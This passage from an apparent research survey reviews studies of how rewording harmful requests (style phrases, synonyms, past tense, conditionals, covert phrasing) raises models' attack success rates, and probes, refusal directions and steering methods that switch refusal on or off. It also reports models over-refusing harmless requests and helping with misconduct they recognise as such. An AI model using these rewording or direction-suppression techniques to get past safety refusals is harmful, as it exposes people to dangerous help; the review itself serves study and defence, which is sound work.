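A harmful request can also contain a phrase that only sets the form of the answer, such as "create a list of". In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) tested whether such phrases affect refusal. They collected 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks and had GPT-4o cut each one down to its harmful core, using only words from the original. They gave both versions to 36 models, and 32 had a higher attack success rate with the style phrase. The rate rose most in Mistral's models, while in Llama and Gemma models it increased only slightly or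 decreased.

Removing a style phrase such as "create a list of" may change what is being requested, although Xiao and colleagues consider these phrases irrelevant to the harm. The remaining text may be just the name of something dangerous, with no indication of what the user wants. A model might respond with a harmless definition, which would lower the attack success rate even if the model were just as willing to help with harm. The comparison across 36 models is therefore weaker evidence than its size suggests.

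Their training experiments avoid this problem because they keep the test requests the same and change the model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions, either all asking for lists or all asking for poems. The attack success rate rose most sharply on harmful requests in the same style as the training data. Whether the style phrase came at the beginning or the end made little difference. Mixing in instructions without style phrases reduced the effect.

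The model had apparently learned to associate the style with helpful answers. The open training data for the OLMo models supports this explanation, because style phrases that raised the attack success rate shared more two-word sequences with that data than other style phrases did.

Training Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 harmless poem instructions, with no examples of refusals, raised its attack success rate on poem-style harmful requests by 39 points. Adding 50 examples of refusals in mixed styles limited the rise to 17 points, and putting those 50 examples into poem style eliminated it. For list-style instructions, the mixed examples worked about as well as the matched ones.

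As with the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, the important factor seems to be whether the training data includes both refusals and helpful answers to requests in a given form.

### Single words and ordinary paraphrases

Changing one word can affect whether a model refuses. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the word that named the harm with a synonym that had no harmful associations, refusal of harmful requests fell by 8 to 23 points across eight open models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. Adding an unrelated alarming word to the end of harmful requests that the models had sometimes answered raised refusal by 10 to 49 points.

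The synonyms affected how often the models refused more than how harmful their answers were, which rose by at most 4 points as scored by a separate judge. Some models presumably stopped refusing but still gave cautious or useless answers. The researchers couldn't find a suitable synonym for about a quarter of the requests, because some harms have no innocent-sounding name. Language models checked whether the synonyms preserved the meaning, so small changes in meaning may have gone undetected.

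Despite these results, rewording a request does not always weaken refusal. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) wrote 370 harmful requests in five forms: the original, an English paraphrase, an indirect question, a Chinese translation and a mixture of Chinese and English. They tested every version on five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Paraphrasing changed the share of harmful answers by between −5.1 and +1.6 percentage points, if anything making the models slightly safer. No form was consistently the most dangerous.

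Individual requests changed in both directions, which those averages don't show. Depending on the model, between 5.4% and 13.0% of the requests got a safe answer in the original wording and a harmful one in at least one other form. Randomness doesn't explain this, because no request went from safe to unsafe when the researchers gave two of the models the original wording five times each at temperature zero. Changes in meaning don't explain it either, since leaving out the versions that a judge thought had changed the intent made almost no difference. Harmless questions from XSTest were about as unstable, with 6% to 18% newly refused in at least one form.

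This is hard to explain if refusal depends on overall resemblance to the wording of training examples. Paraphrasing should then have reduced refusal across all requests, although the paraphrases did keep many of the original words. The mixed account, in which harm and particular surface cues both contribute, explains the result better. A paraphrase may remove a cue from one request and add one to another, so the effects largely cancel out and only borderline requests switch between refusal and compliance. Rewriting every request in the past tense changes the same feature in the same direction each time, so the effects add up.

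### Newer models

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, which covered three models from late 2025, appears to be the latest published test of how tense affects refusal in chat models. There seems to be no published test on a chat model released in 2026. The closest is *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026), which tested image generators and found that a single past-tense rewording succeeded about a third of the time.

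The late-2025 study wrote 60 requests about harms relevant to West Africa, such as local fraud schemes, and put each into several time frames. It gave each model one try per version. The shares of safe answers to the English versions were:

| Model | Past | Present | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.7% | 61.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8.3% | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.0% | 40.0% | 56.7% |

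In this study, putting requests in the past tense made all three models less safe, even without repeated tries. The study's example of a present-tense request is already a "how to" question, so a change from commands to questions is less likely to explain the result than it was in 2024.

But the models also gave unsafe answers to many of the present-tense requests, which suggests that some requests were too mild for them to refuse reliably. One asks how to cheat in a supervised exam, and a teacher could easily ask the past-tense version. An answer counted as safe also isn't necessarily a refusal. A guess about how students will cheat in ten years is unlikely to help anyone cheat today, which may be partly why the future tense looked safest. The study shows that the effect of tense persisted into late 2025, but its figures aren't a good estimate of how often these models would help with something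 seriously dangerous.

There is better evidence on how models released in 2026 respond to requests that play down the wrongdoing involved. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 270 research scenarios. Each scenario had four versions of a request for help with misconduct, ranging from very open to very covert. On average, the models refused 85% of the most open requests and 33% of the most covert ones.

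The models could usually still recognize that the covert requests were wrong. When the researchers asked them whether fulfilling a request would be misconduct, they answered yes for 98% of the most open versions and 91% of the most covert. They also answered yes for about a quarter of harmless requests, but this tendency to over-flag is far too small to explain the 91%. Yet they helped with 66% of the most covert requests that they identified as misconduct. The rate varied widely between models. Across all four versions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped with 5.9% of the requests that it had identified as misconduct, and the much older GPT-4o helped with 72.5%.

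A covert request can leave out or soften relevant facts, so it can change more than the wording. But recognition fell by 7 points while refusal fell by 52, so failure to understand the request can explain only a small part of the drop in refusal. Telling the models to assess each request before responding raised refusal from 58% to 87% across all the misconduct requests, but only from 2% to 6% for harmless ones. The models evidently had much of the knowledge they needed but often didn't act on it. However, Meguimtsop and Acuna point out that a model's judgment of a request when asked to assess it doesn't establish what the model represents internally while answering that request.

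## What do models represent internally when they refuse?

Models that help with misconduct can often identify it as misconduct when asked. To find out whether they also represent the harm while answering, researchers examine the numbers a model computes as it reads a request. These numbers contain information about harm that is partly separate from the decision to refuse. It is harder to establish how much that information depends on the request's wording.

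### Probes, directions and features

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activation, and the layer adds to these numbers before passing them on. In Llama 3.1 8B, each activation has 4,096 numbers. A single number is rarely informative by itself, so researchers look for combinations that are.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations without changing the model. To build one that detects harmful requests, they run labelled requests through the model, record the activation $x$ at a chosen token and layer, and fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive for harmful requests and negative for harmless ones.

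Another method is to average the activations for harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result is a difference-of-means direction, which we can picture as an arrow from the typical harmless request to the typical harmful one. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

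Steering tests what a direction does. Researchers add a multiple of it to the activations while the model is running,

$$x' = x + \alpha r$$

and see how the model's behaviour changes. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength.

Sparse autoencoders can find directions that nobody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

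$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

The $d_j$ are fixed directions, called features, and for any one token almost all the weights $z_j$ are zero. Researchers infer what a feature means from the texts that activate it, so its label is an interpretation and may be wrong.

### Readable information may go unused

A probe can read information that the model itself doesn't use, as happened with the small transformer that Vegner and colleagues describe.

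Reblitz-Richardson found something similar in Olmo 3 7B. A probe could read moral content from the model's activations with 100% accuracy at every stage of training tested. To see what the model used, Reblitz-Richardson took 42 pairs of closely matched requests, copied part of the activations from one request into the other, and measured how far the model's response shifted. Copying more of the moral content shifted the model's moral judgments further, but its refusals shifted no further once the copied part included a single direction for harm. About three quarters of what drove the refusals lay outside the moral content.

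So Olmo 3 represents more about the morality of a request than it uses when refusing. This may not be true of other models. In a less thorough comparison, Llama 3.1 8B seemed to use broader moral content when refusing.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known direction in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They found that strengthening this one direction in a chat model's activations made the model refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it made the model much less likely to refuse harmful ones. They chose the direction for its effect on behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) extends the finding beyond English.

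The researchers found this direction by comparing harmful requests, most of which the model refused, with harmless ones, most of which it answered. The direction could therefore represent harm, the decision to refuse, or a mixture of the two. If it represents only the decision, we can't learn from it whether the model reached that decision through a rule or through resemblance.

### Probes that fail on new data

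Several studies had reported that probes detect harmful requests almost perfectly. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether such probes really detect harm. They used seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on one set of harmful requests and one set of ordinary instructions, mostly using the last token's activation in the last layer.

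The probes scored above 98% on new requests from the same datasets. The researchers then tried requests from other datasets:

| Test requests | Share the probes labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Same datasets as in training | 98.8–100% |
| Harmless, from a new dataset (Dolly) | 79.2–95.2% |
| Harmful, from a new dataset (HarmBench) | 0–30.5% |
| Harmful, from a new dataset (AdvBench) | 0.4–43.4% |

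The probes labelled most of the new harmful requests harmless, whereas guessing would have mislabelled only half. Using larger models did not help, and the probe that got every HarmBench request wrong was applied to a 27-billion-parameter model.

On familiar data, a classifier that only counted words and short phrases, with no access to the model, did nearly as well as the probes. It usually scored above 95% and never below 84%. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done little to combine words, scored 94% to 98%. A high score on these datasets evidently doesn't require much understanding of the request.

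Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in requests with something harmless and keep the rest of the sentence the same, so that a question about making a weapon became one about making bread. The probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these new requests as harmless. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless requests, accuracy returned to between 83% and 100%. The probes had apparently learned to recognize the wording around the harmful content. They also reacted to alarming words, and flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless questions.

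A weakness of the swap test is that some of the altered requests are barely English, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", because GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that looked or sounded like the original words. A probe trained on ordinary instructions might flag such a request because it is odd, and paraphrasing would remove the oddness along with the frame. This could explain some of the effect, but probably not failures this large.

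### A flaw in the contrast

Do these results mean that the models themselves represent only surface patterns? Suppose that an activation has just two numbers, one for harm and one for format. Harm is +1 or −1. Format is +3 for a question typical of harmful benchmarks and −3 for an ordinary instruction. If every harmful training request has the benchmark format and every harmless one has the ordinary format, the training set contains only two kinds of activation, (1, 3) and (−1, −3). Their difference is

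$$(1, 3) - (-1, -3) = (2, 6)$$

so a probe along this direction scores a request as 2 × harm + 6 × format. It is perfect on familiar data. But a harmless request in the benchmark format scores −2 + 18 = 16, and the probe calls it harmful. A harmful request in the ordinary format scores 2 − 18 = −16, and the probe calls it harmless.

Wang and colleagues found these two kinds of failure, yet in this example the model represents harm perfectly. The probe misses it because its training data doesn't separate harm from format. If the harmful and harmless requests share a format, the difference between them is (1, 3) − (−1, 3) = (2, 0), and the probe measures only harm. Refusal training has the same problem when a surface cue appears only in refused examples.

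Wang and colleagues accept that the probes may be at fault rather than the models. When they asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on every dataset tested. But this test used the ordinary datasets, where counting words also works well, and left out the requests with swapped content, so it is weaker evidence than it looks.

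Better evidence comes from probes trained on XSTest, in which harmful and harmless questions share alarming words. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested each probe on a type of question left out of its training data. The measure was AUC, the chance that a random harmful request gets a higher score than a random harmless one. The probes had AUCs between 0.88 and 0.93 on four models, while the best text-only classifier had 0.73. So the activations contained information about harm that the text-only classifiers could not get from the words.

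These were base models, so the information was there before any refusal training. The same probes worked about as well on the chat models built from them.

The probes' performance fell to between 0.67 and 0.84 on OR-Bench, compared with 0.64 for the text-only classifier. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the requests labeled harmless in OR-Bench's hard subset. The benchmark's labels are unreliable, so some of those requests may be harmful, but Tsatsos is probably right that the probes were partly responding to the appearance of harm.

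The study also helps explain the very low accuracies in *False Sense of Security*. A probe classifies a request as harmful when its score exceeds a threshold. The threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful questions caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's, even though the probes ranked OR-Bench's requests better than chance. Wang and colleagues reported accuracy at a fixed threshold, so some of their probes may also have ranked unfamiliar requests better than the accuracies suggest. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites work by Fomin in which moving to an unfamiliar dataset lowered AUC by 8 to 16 points, a far smaller drop. Fomin also found that the dataset shortcuts identified with a sparse autoencoder did not cause that drop, so a poor contrast may not be the only reason probes do worse on unfamiliar data.

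Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built a much larger set of contrasts. They took harmful requests from 31 public datasets and paired each with a harmless version that kept as many of its words as possible. One pair differs in whether the user wants to print banknotes or stage money. When a word kept appearing only in the harmful requests, or only in the harmless ones, they used it in the other kind in later pairs.

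On seven models of the Qwen 2.5 family, probes trained on these pairs made fewer errors as the models got larger. The error followed a power law,

$$E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}$$

where $E$ is 1 − AUC, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants that depend on the task. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with steering strength.) The test requests were the same for every model. If the probes had only been detecting words, model size should have made little difference. The improvement suggests that larger models represent the distinction between harmful and harmless requests more clearly, although the probes on larger models also have more numbers to work with.

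### Separating harm from refusal

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the refusal direction represents harm. It compares activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last token of the whole input, which comes slightly later because chat software adds a few formatting tokens after the request. The model has processed the full request at both points, but at the second it is about to start its answer.

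The researchers first found where two groups usually sit, harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered. In both groups the model behaved correctly, so harm and refusal go together and we can't tell which of them separates the groups. They then looked at the model's mistakes:

| | At the end of the request | Just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request that the model answered | Closer to the harmful group | Closer to the answered group |
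| Harmless request that the model refused | Closer to the harmless group | Closer to the refused group |

So activations at the end of the request seem to reflect whether the request is harmful, and those just before the answer what the model will do. In these over-refusals, the model represented the request as harmless but still refused it. This fits Llama 2's response when asked how to kill someone in a video game, which mentioned the game but still refused to explain.

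Refused harmless requests are the more informative of the two kinds of mistake. A harmful request that the model answered could be close to the harmful group simply because it uses similar words. If alarming words caused the model to refuse a harmless request, they should also have moved its representation toward the harmful group, but at the end of the request that representation was closer to the harmless group.

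Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the request. It was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. Steering along either one made models refuse harmless requests. To test whether the two directions do the same thing, they needed a case in which recognizing harm would lead to a different answer than refusing would.

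In one experiment, researchers described a request to the model and asked whether it could cause harm, telling the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Without steering, the model answered "No" for a request about making a cake. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

This shows that the directions have different effects, and that the harmfulness direction can change a model's judgment of a request. It is less clear that refusal steering leaves that judgment unchanged, because "No" is a natural way to begin a refusal and the refusal direction might produce it however the model judges the request. In slides on the study, Zhao and colleagues give an example in which refusal steering also produces "No" for a plainly harmful request. They conclude that this direction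 mainly triggers refusal wording. If so, we can't tell from a "No" under refusal steering whether the model still considers the cake harmless.

### Whether the two studies conflict

*False Sense of Security* (Wang and colleagues) and *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao and colleagues) have mostly compatible results, although the first seems to show that activations reflect surface patterns and the second that they contain a concept of harm. The first paper showed that a probe trained on a poor contrast learns the wrong thing, and the second found a direction in the activations that changes the model's judgment of harm. Both findings can be true of the same model, as in the example with two numbers.

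The studies conflict on one point. Wang and colleagues plotted activations along the directions in which they vary most, found that harmful requests and their harmless rewrites lay close together, and concluded that structure shapes the representations more than meaning does. But a signal can affect behaviour without accounting for much of the variation. In Reblitz-Richardson's study, Olmo 3's refusal direction was among the 10% of dimensions that varied least, so such a plot would probably miss it.

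Zhao and colleagues' direction may reflect surface cues too. It is also a difference between averages for harmful and harmless requests, so it can include anything else that distinguishes them. Using it to change the verdict on a cake shows that it includes something about harm, but doesn't rule out surface cues.

Zhao and colleagues argue that a model's internal representation of harm is more robust than its refusals. In one supporting test, a detector based on the harmfulness direction in Qwen 2 caught 75% of the persuasively worded harmful requests that the model had not refused, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, caught 17.8%. However, in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) found that the harm signal in a newer model weakened as the wording became less explicit, even though the user's aim stayed the same. The harm signal therefore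 seems to depend partly on wording, though perhaps less than refusal does.

According to *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a model that fails to refuse because its harm signal is weak would need more or better safety data, while a model whose signal is intact but unused would need a stronger connection between that signal and refusal. *HARC* (2026), for example, strengthens this connection by training models to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions.

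### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are incomplete, are beyond their abilities or assume the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 sets of requests, including these, several kinds of harmful requests and XSTest's harmless questions. They computed a refusal direction for each set in three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters.

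The refusal directions for different kinds of requests differed considerably. In Gemma 2 9B, typical cosine similarities were between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. Directions for harmful requests were closer to one another than to those for unclear or impossible ones. Yet steering along any of them affected how often the model refused about equally. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusal. One direction made the model stress that it wasn't human, and another made it express confusion.

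The similarity in refusal rates is less striking because the main results used strong steering. Gemma refused at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones, whichever direction the researchers used. When a model refuses nearly everything, refusal rates can't differ much between directions, although Joad and colleagues report a similar pattern at lower strengths. Steering also didn't help Gemma choose what to refuse. Its accuracy was 50% before steering, because the researchers had built the test set that way, and between 49% and 51.5% afterward.

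Suppressing the direction for harmful requests was more selective. It removed most refusals of harmful requests, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the unclear, impossible or humanizing ones. Those refusals must depend partly on something other than that direction.

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for what different kinds of refusal share. They selected features that were active more often on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. A small group of these features appeared in most of the datasets, but many others, such as features for legal disclaimers, appeared in only one or a few. Steering with ten of the selected features at a time again made the models refuse more, while steering with random features had much weaker effects. The feature labels are less certain than the steering results, because a language model helped to assign them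 and some of the shared features seemed to be about harm in one dataset and about the model's limitations in another.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) controlled the comparison more tightly in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote 213 groups of four requests with nearly the same wording. One request in a group might ask for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist, which the model can't provide, and another for a real person's private number, which it shouldn't provide. Each of these two had a harmless, answerable counterpart. The researchers subtracted the activations for each counterpart from those for the refused request, which removed much of the influence of topic and wording.

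The resulting directions for lack of knowledge and for safety had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, higher than most in Joad and colleagues' study. Matching the topics may be one reason. The figures also come from the layer where the directions were most alike, and cosine similarity is an imperfect guide to whether two directions have the same effect. In Tsatsos's study, the direction separating harmful from harmless requests rotated by 17 to 35 degrees between a base model and its successors, but the size of the rotation did not predict how well a probe transferred.

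Probes trained on safety refusals classified the knowledge pairs with 80% to 86% accuracy, but probes trained on knowledge refusals classified the safety pairs with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more heavily on the shared mechanism.

Another possible explanation is that probes trained on the knowledge pairs learned to detect unfamiliar names, which would not help with safety. Many of these pairs differ in whether a name is real or invented. The probes got about 95% right on pairs of the same kind, as we'd expect if they had learned such an easy cue.

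Signals specific to each kind of refusal became pronounced only in the last few layers. Son and colleagues therefore propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. A steering test gave this some support, since in the example they report, steering along the part specific to one kind of refusal changed the reason the model gave. But the reason may still have played a part in the decision, because a model has to detect a private phone number or an invented person before it can commit to refusing. The late signals may just prepare the wording of the answer.

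A shared mechanism for refusing is compatible with either a rule or surface similarity, because both could trigger it.

### Different kinds of harm

The signals that lead up to a refusal are more informative about that question. If a model followed a single rule about harm in general, we might expect it to represent theft, abuse and fraud as cases of the same thing. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, tested how far this is true in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They wrote closely matched harmful and harmless requests in 11 categories, and computed one harm direction $v_c$ for each category and a general direction $v_g$ for all of them together. They then removed the general part from each category's direction:

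$$\tilde{v}_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat{v}_g)\,\hat{v}_g$$

where $\hat{v}_g$ is the general direction scaled to length one. The remainder $\tilde{v}_c$ is perpendicular to general harm. If all of a model's information about harm were in the general direction, the remainder would contain only the topic, and steering along it should not make harmless requests seem harmful.

The remainders for several categories had an effect when tested with the same "Certainly" or "No" question as in Zhao and colleagues' study. Those for hate and harassment and for adult content had the largest effects in all three models, while those for some other categories had little or no effect. The categories ranked very similarly across models, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.97.

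A larger effect on judgment did not always mean a larger effect on refusal. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the hate and harassment remainder increased the share of harmless requests that the model called harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but made the model refuse only 1.0% of harmless requests. The illegal activity remainder increased harmful judgments by just 5.1 points, but made the model refuse 7.1%. Harm judgments could therefore change without a matching change in refusals, even though the researchers steered more of the input in the refusal test.

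If a model represents harm by category, its refusals could depend on similarity of meaning, since new requests would resemble particular kinds of refused example. But the model could also judge harm more generally. Park and colleagues found that steering along a remainder at one layer usually strengthened the general harm direction at later layers, even though the two were perpendicular at the steered layer. The model may detect particular kinds of harm first and then combine them into a general judgment. A rule could use that judgment, provided the model also formed it for kinds of harm that refusal training had not covered.

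### Models that reason before answering

In models that write out their reasoning first, refusal depends on more than the activations at the end of the request. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) examines one such model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Changing the model's activations reversed fewer than half of its refusals when its original reasoning stayed in place, and nearly all of them when it could write new reasoning. The written reasoning evidently helped to sustain the refusals.

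Reblitz-Richardson also found that the reasoning of GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, could lead it either to refuse or to comply. In models like these, a probe that reads only the request may correctly detect that the model is inclined to refuse but still fail to predict whether it will. Yang and colleagues did not establish which parts of the reasoning mattered. The model's unsteered reasoning tended to discuss ethics, but they did not test whether removing those passages would make the model more likely to comply.

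## Why does grammatical form affect refusal?

Grammatical form affects refusal because models seem to use it as one cue among several. They learn at least part of this reliance from their training examples, and more varied examples can greatly reduce it.

The past-tense study did not separate the effect of tense from the effect of turning commands into questions. A later study tests each change separately and looks for the cause inside the models and in their training data. But grammar can also cause model errors in many areas besides refusal.

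### Sentence patterns and subject areas

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that language models learn to link syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech, with subject areas. For example, "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" both consist of an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and another verb. The second question is nonsense, but they found that a model could still answer it with "France".

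To test this, the researchers took pairs such as Paris and France from a collection of facts based on Wikipedia, and gave each kind of fact its own template, such as "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". The templates were all this vague so that only their grammar, not their meaning, would indicate the kind of fact. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on about 21,600 of these sentences, then had them complete sentences with the final name missing. The chat versions got 92% to 94% right when each fact was in its usual template, but only 40% to 51% when it was in the template for another kind of fact.

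The models had learned to rely on the template, but the prompts contained little other information about the answer. For example, "The United Kingdom is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" could reasonably end in "London" or "England". In one test the expected answer was "London", but a model that had learned this template from facts about countries wrote "England". So a model will use grammar as a clue when the meaning leaves the answer open. The meaning of a harmful request is usually clear, and the question is whether the model still relies on grammar in that case.

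The Paris example is also unusual. When the researchers filled the templates with random words, the models answered correctly only 13% to 24% of the time with the usual template and 24% to 27% with another, so the usual template didn't help once the words made no sense. Zewe overstates this result in *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, writing that models often answered correctly even when the question was complete nonsense.

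Shaib and colleagues also looked for the problem in models trained on ordinary data. When OLMo 2 7B judged whether tweets were positive or negative, it was 85% accurate on synonym versions of some templates and 48% accurate on synonym versions of others. Some gap was expected, because the researchers had grouped the templates by whether the model answered correctly with the original wording. They also found that templates from harmless tasks could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Safety Mirage* (2025) describes a similar problem in models that process images and text, where the first word of a question had become associated with refusal or compliance.

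### Eight forms of the same request

The fullest study of grammar and refusal is by Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*. They used the same 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests as the past-tense study, along with 100 harmless requests on similar subjects. All were originally commands, which linguists call imperatives. A language model rewrote each one in seven other forms:

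- a question in the present, past or future tense
- a question in the passive voice
- a statement (declarative)
- a hypothetical (conditional)
- a version built around a noun instead of a verb (nominalized), as when "bake bread" becomes "the baking of bread"

The researchers tested 16 open models from eight families, giving each model ten tries at every request. Conditionals had the highest ASR@10 in all 16 models. The gap between conditionals and commands ranged from 15 points in Tülu 3 70B to 71 points in Apertus 8B. Larger models did not reliably have smaller gaps, and in the Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek families the larger model had the wider gap.

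Allowing ten tries makes the gap look bigger. For Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model that the researchers studied in more detail, the gap was 60 points with ten tries but 24 with a single answer and no randomness. In the single-answer test, the model gave harmful answers to none of the 100 commands, 11 of the present-tense questions, 17 of the past-tense questions and 24 of the conditionals. For this model, changing a command into a question therefore raised the attack success rate by 11 points, and putting the question in the past tense added another 6.

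As in the past-tense study, some of the rewrites may have changed what the user was asking for. The researchers told the rewriting model to preserve the meaning and checked the grammar by hand, but they don't report checking the meaning separately. They did count an answer as a success only if their judge model rated it harmful, which should exclude many innocuous answers. The judge agreed with human labels on 92% of 120 answers. In nine of the ten disagreements, the judge labeled an answer a refusal while the human labeled it compliance, so the true success rates could be slightly higher.

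Earlier results suggest that questions are not always riskier than commands. In *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), rewriting 440 commands as questions changed eight models' compliance rates by between +2 and −13 percentage points. Six of the eight refused the questions slightly more often. This test allowed one try per request and included milder subjects, such as legal advice. Its questions also seem to have been phrased like "Can you teach me how to ...?", which makes the same request as a command. A question about how something happens may have a different effect.

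Latif and colleagues tested newer closed models on the same benchmark. They averaged compliance over six changes of writing style, including turning the command into a question. The average rose from 17.0% to 19.3% for GPT-5.5, from 18.2% to 19.9% for Claude Sonnet 5, and from 23.2% to 23.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. One style could have had a larger effect than the average shows, and none of the six was a conditional. The large effects that Klerings and colleagues found are well supported for open models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, but may not apply to the latest closed ones.

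### Do the models still recognize the harm?

A model might answer a harmful request phrased as a conditional because it doesn't detect the harm in that form. To test this, Klerings and colleagues built a simple probe from the models' activations on commands. The probe classifies a request as harmful if the request's activations are closer to the average for harmful commands than for harmless ones. It was right about 70% of the time on new requests in each of the eight forms.

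They conclude that the models still recognize harm in every form but fail to act on it. The constant accuracy does suggest that changing the grammar doesn't affect whatever the probe detects. But the accuracy is only 70%, and guessing would get 50%. If a probe misses 30 of 100 harmful requests and the model answers 24, the probe could have missed all 24. The probe might also be detecting words associated with harmful subjects, most of which would remain after a change of grammar.

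It would be more informative to take the requests that a model answered and check whether the probe classified them as harmful, as Zhao and colleagues did in their study of harmfulness and refusal. The probe is also crude, because it averages over every token and every layer, so the models may represent harm better than its accuracy suggests. The models may well still recognize harm, but this test is only weak evidence that they do.

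### A feature for commands

To find out how grammar affects refusal, the researchers looked for features in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B that feed into its refusal direction. They adapted a method from *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025). Let $R$ be the strength of the refusal signal at layer 15, and $d_i$ the direction of a feature in an earlier layer. The score

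$$RG_i = d_i \cdot \nabla_x R$$

estimates how much a small increase in that feature would strengthen the refusal signal. The researchers averaged this score over harmful conditionals that the model had answered, because a small push might turn those answers into refusals.

They kept the 50 highest-scoring features in each layer that were also more active on commands than on conditionals in a separate collection of ordinary text. From these, they chose features with labels related to grammar or phrasing. They focused on one labeled "imperative forms of verbs and expressions related to actions or commands", and steered the model along it:

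| Requests | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 97 harmful requests in other forms, all answered | Strengthen the imperative feature | The model refused 100% |
| The same | Strengthen a random feature | The model refused 18% on average |
| Harmless requests in other forms, all answered | Strengthen the imperative feature | The model refused 49% to 66%, depending on the form |
| 100 harmful commands, all refused | Weaken the imperative feature | Refusal stopped in 23%, with harmful help in 8% |
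| 25 harmless commands, all refused | Weaken the imperative feature | The model answered 36% |

The 100% is less surprising than it looks because the researchers selected features for their power to strengthen refusal, then chose the steering strength that worked best for this one. They did neither for the random features. The more important finding is that a feature related to commands was among those that strongly affected refusal.

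Features related to content also affect refusal. Lee, Breck and Arditi studied the same model and found that strengthening a feature for infectious disease made the model refuse a harmless question about a laboratory experiment. Strengthening a feature for scams made it refuse to explain how to get a client to pay for a service. The refusal signal in this model therefore seems to depend on both form and content.

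The meaning of the imperative feature is less clear. A language model wrote its label, and several other features that worked nearly as well had labels about "how to" phrases or instructions. The researchers repeated the search in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the features they report there also relate to instructions or guidance. Strengthening them turned 97% and 98% of harmful answers into refusals.

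A "how to" question is not a command, so these features may partly detect that the user wants instructions. This matters for harm because instructions are often more dangerous than a general description. Some of the apparent sensitivity to grammar may therefore be sensitivity to the kind of answer requested, which also seemed to matter in Jordan's study of requests for explanations.

### Is a command necessary for refusal?

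Klerings and colleagues conclude that syntax is "a necessary but not sufficient condition for refusal". The claim that it is not sufficient is well supported, because when they gave three models 60 everyday requests phrased as commands, the models refused 1% or less.

The evidence does not support the idea that refusal requires a command. Among the seven other grammatical forms, Gemma 2 2B refused 98 of the 100 harmful requests written as statements and 76 of the 100 written as conditionals.

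Weakening the imperative feature stopped refusal in only 23% of harmful commands, which gives us no reason to think that the feature is necessary for refusal. The steering may have left some of the signal in place, or similar features may have compensated for the weakened one. The feature could still be necessary even though the imperative form is not, because a statement such as "I need a bread recipe" functions as a command and might activate the feature too.

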